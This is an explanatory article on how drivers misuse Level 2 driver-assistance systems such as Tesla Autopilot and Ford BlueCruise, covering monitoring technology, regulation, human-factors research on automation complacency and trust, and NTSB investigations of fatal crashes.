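# Misuse of Tesla Autopilot and other Level 2 driver-assistance systems

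## What Level 2 driver assistance asks of the driver

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Others include Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. Carmakers have put such systems in millions of vehicles, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

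Drivers misuse a Level 2 system when they rely on it where its limits require a human to supervise or take control. Some misuse is unintended, as when a driver's attention drifts on a long, uneventful road. Other misuse is deliberate, and drivers have slept or read behind the wheel. A few have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has warned about misuse since it investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida.

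### The SAE levels

The term "Level 2" comes from a six-level scale first issued in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a legal order on crash reporting, restates most of the scale in plain words. Level 0 means no driving automation. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 feature can handle both under some circumstances, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the human must take back control when it issues a request. A Level 4 system needs no human on standby under the limited conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere.

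The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person in the driver's seat is driving at every level up to and including Level 2, even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. The levels describe features, so one car can operate at Level 0, 1 or 2 during a single trip. Warnings are outside the scale because they neither drive the car nor change the driver's role. Automatic emergency braking is also a separate function, which carmakers may fit at any level.

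SAE's scale is a technical description and has no legal force of its own. At Level 2, it assigns supervision to the driver, but it doesn't determine who is liable for damages or criminally responsible when that supervision fails.

### What the car leaves to the driver

Drivers can easily underestimate how much a Level 2 system leaves to them, because it can seem to handle all the driving for hours. The best public account of one system's gaps is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. The car's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, keeps the lane, holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, however, its cruise control by design does not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors too easily mistake a sign or a bridge support for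 a stopped car, and that braking hard for a false detection endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Emergency braking is separate and has its own limits, and drivers could switch it off and still use BlueCruise.

The driver has to spot hazards such as a stopped car without knowing exactly which ones the software will miss. The NTSB describes the driver's main role as monitoring the automation, and says its earlier investigations showed how hard people find this.

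Level 2 systems require this constant supervision, but it is doubtful that they make driving safer. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often, and the institute concluded that Level 2 works mainly as a convenience. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current software.

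### Four products, and what Tesla calls them now

The main products differ in where they work and whether the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The BlueCruise entries are for the 2022 Mach-E.

| System | Where it works | Hands | Main check on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Clearly marked lanes, chiefly on highways | On the wheel | Steering force, plus a cabin camera in newer cars |
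| FSD (Supervised) | Highways, junctions and city streets | May leave the wheel in recent versions while the camera registers eyes on the road | Cabin camera |
| BlueCruise, hands-required | Roads with visible lane markings, up to 113 mph | On the wheel | Steering force and camera |
| BlueCruise, hands-free | Mapped limited-access highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, up to 80 mph | Off | Camera |
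| Super Cruise | Highways that GM has mapped | Off | Camera |

"Hands-free" changes nothing about the level. All of these are Level 2, and the eyes must stay on the road in every row.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) defines Autopilot as Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of surrounding traffic, running together with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. FSD (Supervised), formerly Full Self-Driving Beta, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tesla moves full self-driving software to monthly subscription plan* (2026), but it still needs an attentive driver.

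Tesla has largely stopped selling Autopilot in its home market. In January 2026, the company dropped it as standard equipment on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America (Electrek, 2026). Those cars come with only the cruise control, and buyers who want automated steering must subscribe to FSD (Supervised) at $99 a month. Existing owners keep what they bought, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*. Many cars on the road therefore still have Autopilot, and most of the research on misuse concerns it.

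Tesla has also changed the names of its features, partly under pressure from regulators. California's motor-vehicle department found in December 2025 that Tesla had used both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. The department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that by February Tesla had stopped marketing cars in the state under the name Autopilot. A software update that month renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate on Autosteer" without changing how the feature behaved, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rebrands Autopilot Features in New 2026.2.9 Software Update* (2026). A later update, however, introduced a name that suggests more automation. It replaced "Autopilot" with "Self-Driving" on the car's screens, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

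Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" first in China, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026), and then in Europe in October 2026. The German transport ministry had called the old name somewhat misleading, and Centrum.cz's *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“* (2026) reports that Tesla offered the change while seeking Germany's vote for EU approval. Basic Autopilot kept its name in Europe.

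American buyers still get "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) confirms that version 15, which began reaching customers on 21 November 2026, still needs a driver watching the road at all times. Elon Musk had said in April that an unsupervised version would "probably" arrive by the end of the year.

### How the car checks that someone is watching

Carmakers monitor drivers in two main ways. Torque sensing detects the small turning forces that a hand puts on the steering wheel. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, it shows a visual warning after 15 seconds without such force, followed by stronger warnings. Camera monitoring films the driver's face and estimates gaze direction from the head and eyes.

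The camera sequence on the Mach-E shows how such a system escalates. If a driver on a mapped highway at 70 mph looks down at the centre screen, nothing happens for five seconds, during which the car covers about 510 feet. Then a warning lights up on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. (If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the warning is silent at first and the chime comes three seconds later.) If the driver's eyes stay down, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, and it stops if the lane lines aren't visible.

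A Tesla driver who ignores enough warnings is locked out of automated steering for the rest of the trip, and one who gets several lockouts loses it for longer. Braking deals with the immediate danger, while the lockout is a penalty that gives drivers who like the system a reason to keep watching the road.

Each kind of sensor has its blind spots. Torque sensing carries no information about the eyes. A driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel passes, and so does a suitable weight, while an attentive driver with a light grip may get a warning. The camera closes much of that gap, but on the Mach-E the NTSB found several others:

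- Any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset the five-second timer. In principle a driver could look away for more than nine-tenths of a journey and never set off an alert.
- The camera sat on top of the steering column, facing the driver, and could not register a phone held at the top of the wheel. Investigators tested this with a stand-in driver. A gaze aimed at a phone in that position could pass for a gaze at the road.
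- Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction only, so it did not look for drowsiness or drink. A separate Ford feature estimates drowsiness from variations in steering, which means that it works only while the human steers.

No camera can tell whether a driver who faces forward is thinking about the road. Hats and sunglasses can also prevent camera monitoring from working. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's release notes, monitoring will now work more often when drivers wear them and has become less strict in the faster driving profiles. Because Tesla can change the strictness with a software update, a study of how drivers behaved under one version may not describe how they behave under the next.

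### Who investigates and who regulates

The NTSB and NHTSA, two federal agencies with different powers, supply much of the American evidence. The NTSB investigates individual crashes, determines a probable cause and makes nonbinding recommendations. In 2017 it urged NHTSA to require carmakers to record what their automated systems were doing before a crash. NHTSA put a proposal on its agenda in 2024 but withdrew it in 2025. The NTSB closed its old recommendations, judging the response unacceptable, and issued new ones.

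NHTSA can write binding standards, demand information, open defect investigations and require recalls, but its rulemaking can be slow. In 2024 it required new cars to have automatic emergency braking that meets a set standard from September 2029, and it has since given the large carmakers until 2031, as Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* reports. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and the NTSB says one is urgently needed.

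In a recall, a manufacturer has a safety defect on record and legally owes owners a remedy, which can be a software update instead of a repair at the dealer. In December 2023 Tesla filed a defect report for about two million cars with Autopilot and changed the warnings and controls by software update. Because the update was a recall remedy, NHTSA could examine whether it worked. The agency opened a recall query in April 2024, after further crashes and its own tests of updated cars. It also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out related updates, which look the same to an owner as recall updates, without including them in the recall.

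NHTSA's other main tool is the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Under the version in force since June 2025, a manufacturer must report a crash within five days of learning about it if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A tow-away alone now triggers a report only for Levels 3 to 5, although the NTSB's 2026 report still lists it as a trigger for Level 2. Companies that do not comply risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

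The resulting counts are a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, which learned of 83 percent of its cases this way. Ford's data feed did not include air-bag deployment, and Ford learned of one of the two fatal Mach-E crashes from an owners' forum, two weeks late. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. NHTSA cautions that the figures are not adjusted for how many cars each company has on the road or how far they travel. The database also covers only crashes, so it leaves out misuse that doesn't lead to one, such as a driver sleeping on the way home and arriving safely.

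### What it means to hand over control

Delegating to a Level 2 system can mean three things, though discussions of how readily people delegate to machines often treat it as one act. A driver can switch the system on and keep watching the road, which is the intended use. A driver can supervise less, with longer glances away and slower reactions, often through an unintended lapse in attention. Or a driver can decide to stop supervising and sleep or read.

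A driver may be very reluctant to delegate at one of these steps and much less so at another. An owner who distrusts Autosteer and never uses it is very reluctant, and researchers call this disuse if the system would have helped. An owner who hesitates for a month, gets used to the system and then answers email at 70 mph was somewhat reluctant to switch it on but had very little reluctance to stop watching the road.

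The claim to test is that people's unwillingness to hand over control will limit how much autonomy machines get. On this view, even a machine that can work alone will do so only as far as people let it, and people like to stay in charge. If that is right, people are likely to keep supervising machines well after the machines become good enough to tempt them to stop.

Level 2 driving is a demanding test of whether people will keep supervising automation, because almost everything in the car encourages them to. The manual requires it, alarms enforce it, and the driver's life depends on it. If many drivers stop watching anyway, a general desire for control seems like a weak safeguard. However, crash files and viral videos show only that some drivers stop watching, not how many do.

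The opposite findings also need careful interpretation. A driver monitored by a camera may watch the road only to avoid the warning chime. An American who declines FSD (Supervised) may distrust it, or may not want to spend $99 a month. How much autonomy a car gets also depends on manufacturers, who choose what to sell and how strictly to monitor its use, and on regulators, who choose what to allow.

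## Theories of why people stop supervising automation

Most theories of why people stop supervising automation come from research on systems such as chemical plants, ships and aircraft, where engineers automated routine control decades ago and left a person to watch and step in when something went wrong. A driver using Autopilot has a similar job, but the theories fit driving imperfectly. Plants employ and train operators to watch, and a fault there often unfolds over minutes, whereas a driver may have only seconds to respond.

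### The job that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial process control. Designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate and the job of checking the machine. The operator's contribution may become more important as the control system improves, because it comes only when conditions are abnormal.

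Automation also leaves the operator worse prepared for those conditions. Manual skills fade without use, especially judging how far and how fast to move a control. Operators who run a plant by hand also keep track of its current state, and some arrived at the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator who has to take over suddenly has only minimal information to act on.

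The obvious remedies have their own problems. An alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in the system. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Lane steering that works smoothly until the markings end gives drivers just as little warning.

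Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may require the most operator training. Her argument that operators lose skills they don't practice is less convincing for cars, since most owners of Level 2 cars still do some driving by hand. Her point about taking over without knowing what is happening applies to any driver who has just looked up from a phone.

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, defined four terms that later researchers adopted. "Use" means choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" means underuse, and false alarms commonly cause it. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform. The human's role becomes a by-product of the automation,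 which can encourage both misuse and disuse. On this account, a carmaker that automates steering and speed and leaves the driver to handle whatever the system cannot shares responsibility for the misuse that follows.

These definitions leave the driver's intentions unclear. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, which fits a driver whose mind wanders but not one who lies down to sleep. The broader idea of overreliance covers both drivers but does not distinguish between them.

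### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge bases part of her argument on vigilance research, the study of how well people detect rare signals over long periods. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 work, she writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible".

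Mistakes by the car are rare, but a road is full of other events that give a driver reasons to watch it, apart from checking the software. Laboratory results also suggest that rarity is only part of what makes automation difficult to supervise. Lee and See describe a 1989 experiment in which people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who also had other tasks caught far fewer when the automation was highly reliable. To check whether inexperienced volunteers or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the result, the researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and then with infrequent faults, and the pattern held both times.

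Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on such findings in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They attribute complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation that usually works, to how people divide their attention among competing tasks. People attend less to a task that a machine seems to be handling. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem. This makes complacency look less like a character flaw, as does an odd result from 1993. People who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers.

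Some researchers doubt that "complacency" is the right word. Neville Moray argued that a sensible supervisor weighs the effort of looking against the chance of a failure, and so looks less often at a machine that rarely fails. Even ideal monitoring will miss some faults, so to show that a driver was complacent, a researcher would need to show that the driver looked less often than a good supervisor would have, not just that the driver missed a hazard.

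Drivers can also watch the road without noticing what is on it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that people miss objects in plain sight when their attention is elsewhere, and that drivers "zone out" on familiar routes. In some experiments, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even though they had been told to look for them. The current task also strongly influences where drivers look. For example, they check the speedometer more when holding a set speed takes priority over following another car. A system that takes over steering and speed removes some of the tasks that would otherwise direct the driver's eyes, so even a conscientious driver could supervise badly while facing forward.

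In a flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control made people substantially better at detecting failures afterward. This suggests that occasionally handing a task back could help, although a Level 2 car that did so every half hour would lose much of its appeal.

### How trust grows between failures

Attention explains poor supervision during an hour of driving better than it explains a change in behaviour over months. Trust is the usual explanation for the slower change. Lee and See define it as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A driver may trust Autosteer and still steer by hand, or distrust it and leave it on because she is tired.

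Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. A driver whose overall estimate is about right can still misjudge particular functions. For example, a driver who considers BlueCruise reliable in general may not know that its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at highway speeds. In Lee and See's terms, that driver's trust lacks specificity, because the driver trusts the car as a whole rather than particular functions in particular conditions.

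Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People learn what an automatic controller does mainly by relying on it, so reliance can increase their trust. They may also check a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults.

A driver may begin cautiously, watching closely for the first few weeks. The car keeps its lane and she makes few corrections, so her trust rises. Watching now seems to achieve little, and some of her attention goes to the centre screen and later to her messages. She therefore sees fewer of the car's small errors, such as late braking or a drift toward the lane line, which might have limited her trust. When the car meets something it cannot handle, she has to look up, understand the scene and judge whether the car is about to respond before she can act.

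Each link in this chain has some support, but the chain as a whole is a model. For instance, Cai, Demir and colleagues found in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) that 34 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car fixed their gaze on the in-car display for long periods, but Level 3 permits drivers to look away. The slower process, in which months of good performance raise trust and lower supervision, is harder to reproduce in a laboratory session.

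Researchers have modelled the speed of these changes. A simple equation of the kind they use is

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

where T is current trust, P is the trust that present performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. After performance changes, trust closes about 63 percent of the gap in a time τ and 95 percent in three times τ. Trust therefore has inertia, and it can stay high for a while after the system has become worse. In experiments on a simulated plant, a time-series model of this type accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance. The simple version treats gains and losses alike, though, and people do not. Bad behaviour by the automation weighs more heavily than good behaviour, and trust often fails to recover fully after a repair.

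### One rescue in 10,000 miles

A driver's own experience is a poor guide to a system's reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 2 system needs the driver to intervene at random, once per 10,000 miles on average. The chance of driving m miles without having to intervene is then e^(−m/10,000). Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a month without intervening, and about a 30 percent chance of getting through a year.

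A million such drivers cover a billion miles a month and need about 100,000 rescues in total, or more than 3,000 a day. Most of them don't need one that month.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the system were ten times better and needed only one rescue per 100,000 miles, the chance of a clean month would rise only from 90 percent to 99. A clean year is still only about three times as likely with the better system. A driver would need about 30,000 miles without a rescue to rule out a rate of one per 10,000 miles with 95 percent confidence. That takes two and a half years, and a software update could change the rate in the meantime.

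Suppose that drivers catch nine of every ten hazards that need a rescue. Drivers across the fleet miss 10,000 a month, but each driver misses only one in about eight years. The manufacturer then makes the system ten times better, and the drivers, reassured, stop watching altogether. The fleet now needs only 10,000 rescues a month, but drivers miss all of them, so the number of missed rescues stays the same. A missed rescue may not end in a crash, since another driver may brake or the car may drift onto an empty shoulder. When there is no crash, the driver remembers the trip as another uneventful one.

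Real failures are less random than this and cluster at particular junctions, in low sun or where lane markings have worn away. A commuter who sees the same fault every week might learn to handle it, while a neighbour who takes another route may see none for years and be unprepared for one on an unfamiliar road.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

A driver who is not watching the road may have had an attention lapse, may wrongly believe that the car can manage, or may know the risk and accept it for convenience. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) makes similar distinctions: operators may fail to recognise that they can choose between automatic and manual control, may misjudge how well each option would serve them, or may knowingly pick the one with the worse expected outcome. However, this scheme concerns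 decisions, and an attention lapse does not involve one. The third category also may not fit a driver who thinks an hour of email is worth the risk, since he may be choosing the better option by his own standards, even if it is worse for the people around him.

The explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | More experience | Warnings | Knowledge of past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
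| Attention lapse | Gives little protection; long, familiar drives remain risky | Bring the driver back for a time | Gives little protection, because the driver already meant to watch |
| Mistaken belief | Makes supervision worse while failures stay rare | Help if they explain what the car cannot do | Improves supervision, at least where the driver expects the fault |
| Knowing trade | Teaches the driver how much inattention is possible | Get the least response that will silence them, or an attempt to get round them | Changes little, because the driver has already accepted the risk |

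Only drivers who knowingly accept the risk of not supervising, in exchange for some benefit, directly show weak reluctance to delegate. Drivers whose minds wander have not decided to delegate at all, and those who chose to because they overestimated the system might start supervising again if they learned the truth. Drivers who overestimate the system still count as evidence against the claim that people value control for its own sake, because someone who did would keep watching even a car they thought was perfect.

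An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a driver who stops watching is mistaken about the risk or understands and accepts it. Suppose again that a rescue is needed once in 10,000 miles, or about once in 167 hours at a steady 60 mph. If a missed rescue causes $50,000 of harm on average, a driver who would catch it prevents about $300 of expected harm by watching for an hour. A driver who reads instead may know this and accept the risk, perhaps because much of the harm would fall on other people. Or he may think, after a year without needing to intervene, that the rate is one in 100,000 miles, which would make an hour of watching worth only $30. To find out which, someone would have to ask him what he believed or see what he did after learning the true rate.

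Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This is limited evidence that people knowingly accept the risk, because they can also develop a strategy for a predictable fault. A driver who knows that the car mishandles one exit and always takes over there is supervising well. Stronger evidence would be a driver who knows that failures come unpredictably, has no plan for catching them and still looks away.

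The explanations can also combine within seconds. A driver may choose to glance at a message for two seconds, then become absorbed and unintentionally look for ten. Someone who keeps doing this after many such glances has some idea of the risk, so each further episode is harder to excuse as a lapse.

### When errors make people switch off

Experience can also lead people to use automation less. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that operators often underuse automated aids as well as relying on them too much. People who expect perfect performance may abandon a system after seeing it make a mistake. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. Trust also seems to drop sharply below a certain level of reliability, but the studies that Lee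 and See review put that level anywhere from 60 to 90 percent. Those figures come from very different tasks and don't establish a threshold for cars.

A driver who switches the system off no longer sees what it can do, so later improvements may do little to restore her trust. Small early differences between drivers can therefore grow. A buyer who tries Autosteer on a quiet road and likes it may come to trust it more, while one who has a fright in the first week may never use it again.

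People's self-confidence matters as well as their trust in the automation. In one study, a navigation aid's errors made drivers rely on it less, and the effect was stronger in a familiar city, where they felt sure of themselves. In another, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. She connected this to the value that people place on their own skill. These cases are evidence that people are reluctant to delegate, although skilled operators whose status depends on their work have more to lose than a commuter in slow traffic.

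The errors a driver sees affect whether she trusts the system too much or too little. Hard braking for no reason is easy to notice and may lead her to turn the system off. But an attentive driver may never discover that the system fails to respond to a stopped car, because she brakes before it needs to. Drivers could therefore stop using a system because of its false alarms while still overestimating its ability to detect real hazards.

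Disuse also changes who is left to study. If the drivers with the worst early experiences stop using the system, those still using it after a year will trust it more on average than the original buyers did, even if no one driver's trust has risen.

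## Federal investigations of individual fatal crashes

NTSB investigators have reconstructed at least six crashes in which the driver had a Level 2 system switched on, five of them fatal. In all six they concluded that the driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation.

The NTSB looks for the "probable cause" of a crash. It does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, according to its report on the Williston crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The causes the NTSB lists may include another driver's mistake, a carmaker's design or a broken crash barrier.

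| Crash | Speed at impact | Level 2 system on | Driver monitoring record | Driver's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 74 mph (limit 65) | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | 25 seconds of steering force in total | Unknown |
| Culver City, 2018 (no deaths) | 31 mph | Last 14 minutes | 51 seconds of steering force | Unclear |
| Mountain View, 2018 | 71 mph (limit 65) | Last 19 minutes | Steering force for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but none in the last 6 | Probably a phone game |
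| Delray Beach, 2019 | 69 mph (limit 55) | Last 10 seconds | No steering force in the last 8 seconds or so | Unknown |
| San Antonio, 2024 | 75 mph (limit 70) | At least the last 29 seconds | Eyes on the road for 1 of the last 5 seconds | Probably reading the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | 72 mph (limit 45) | Last 103 seconds | Eyes forward for all of the last 5 seconds | Probably using a phone |

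At Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, the NTSB inferred inattention from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. It had more direct evidence in the other three cases.

### Two trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath, which tore off the roof. It continued for about 910 feet and stopped in front of a house. The driver, who was alone, died. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, NHTSA's inquiry into the crash, reports that the car's automatic braking gave no warning and did not engage, and that the driver neither braked nor steered.

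In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected force on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds and had warned the driver seven times to put his hands back on it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Driver in Tesla Autopilot Crash Ignored Vehicle Warnings* (2017). If he touched the wheel only when warned, he held it for less than four seconds each time on average. Torque sensing can miss a light grip, so his hands may have been on the wheel for longer. But after seven warnings he must have known that Autopilot required them there, and he may have been doing only enough to keep the system running.

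The record doesn't show where the driver was looking, but he was probably not watching the road. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, in which the car covered about 760 feet. That was enough time for an attentive driver to react. Investigators could not establish what he was doing during that time.

The NTSB's probable cause listed the truck driver's failure to yield, followed by the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. NHTSA closed its inquiry, which covered 43,781 cars, without identifying a defect. These conclusions are compatible because a design can make misuse easier without being a defect that requires a recall.

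Almost the same crash happened at Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. A truck was crossing a highway from a farm's access road at about 11 mph when a Tesla Model 3 hit the trailer and went underneath, losing its roof, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The Tesla's driver died. The NTSB notes that it was 6:17 a.m., so he may have had less light than the driver at Williston.

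The driver had switched on Autosteer only about ten seconds before the crash. That is too short a time for boredom to reduce vigilance, so if the automation contributed to his inattention, it did so in some other way. He may have come to trust Autopilot over months and shifted his attention elsewhere as soon as it was on. He may also have looked toward the truck and failed to notice it, as drivers without automation sometimes do. The NTSB again blamed overreliance, but the evidence for it is weaker here than at Williston, where the driver had a long record of keeping his hands off the wheel.

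After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop their Level 2 systems from working in conditions outside their design limits, and to find a better way to check that drivers are engaged than measuring steering force. It rates the other five carmakers' responses to the second request as acceptable, but not Tesla's. In the Delray Beach crash, where, as at Williston, traffic could cross the highway, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads as a contributing cause. It also criticised NHTSA for having no way to check whether carmakers had built in such limits.

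### A fault the driver may have known about

On 23 March 2018, a man was driving to work through Mountain View, California, with his 2017 Tesla Model X on Autopilot, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Autopilot steered the car into the paved triangle between the highway's through lanes and a left-side exit ramp. The car was no longer following another vehicle, so its cruise control accelerated toward the set speed of 75 mph, going from 62 to 71 mph in the three seconds before the crash. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died after the car hit the end of a concrete barrier. A crash 11 days earlier had wrecked the barrier's cushion, and the authorities had not replaced it.

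Two months earlier, in Culver City, a Model S had also accelerated when the vehicle in front moved out of its way. The Tesla then hit a fire engine that the other vehicle had blocked from view, parked at the scene of another crash. The Tesla was traveling at about 31 mph, and nobody was hurt. In both cases the cruise control accelerated as it normally does on an open road. A driver who has been letting the car follow traffic must notice within a few seconds that the vehicle ahead is gone and work out why.

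Phone logs showed that a game had been active on the Mountain View driver's phone during the trip. The NTSB calls this a clear example of intentional misuse. The torque record would not have shown the misuse, because the car detected steering force for more than half of the last minute, a much larger share of the time than at Williston.

The driver may also have known that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. His family and a friend said after the crash that he had complained of the car steering toward the same barrier on earlier trips. This evidence is secondhand, and his family had a reason to stress the fault because they sued Tesla, which settled in 2024. But the story also hurt their case, since it meant he had been warned.

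If he did know about the problem, he may have believed that a software update had fixed it, or he may have accepted the risk. He may also have meant to take over at the barrier, as he had presumably done before, but lost track of where he was because of the game. The last explanation seems the most likely, because a driver who expects trouble at one point has little reason to watch the road in the miles before it.

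Lee and See's point that people will rely on automation with a known fault fits this case, but a driver who plans to take over at a particular place must notice when the car gets there. Deliberately playing a game could therefore have caused the driver to miss the place and unintentionally fail to take over.

### San Antonio: one second in five

Unlike the Tesla investigations, the Ford investigations had camera data on where the driver was looking. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Mustang Mach-E home to Houston with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions to a charging station. In the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, the car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither the Mustang's driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid it. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas law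 presumes impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

An attentive driver had time to react. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman who was driving ahead of the Ford and controlling her own speed changed lanes and narrowly missed the Honda. But traffic was light, and a driver had little reason to expect a stopped car. The main sign that the Honda was stopped would have been how quickly it grew in view.

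The camera recorded the following glances in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver's glances at the screen each lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends when carmakers design in-car displays, but he spent too little time looking at the road between them. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. Viewers could detect a hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred did. Driving on a quiet highway at night is closer to the second condition.

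The car had also sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact because the driver was looking away. At the second alert, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead and in plain view. The driver evidently glanced up, since no stronger warning followed, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again instead of supervising the car.

He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", though he acknowledged that he might have glanced at the navigation. He may have sincerely felt attentive while taking in very little, because each look away was short and he kept checking the road. A photograph from two seconds before the crash shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, but he may have been blinking. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and police who checked him at the scene found no sign of intoxication.

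The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise, and listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. It ruled out inexperience because the driver had bought the car new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and seemed to understand the system. But he could have known BlueCruise well without knowing about the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles, so he may have been mistaken about what the car would do.

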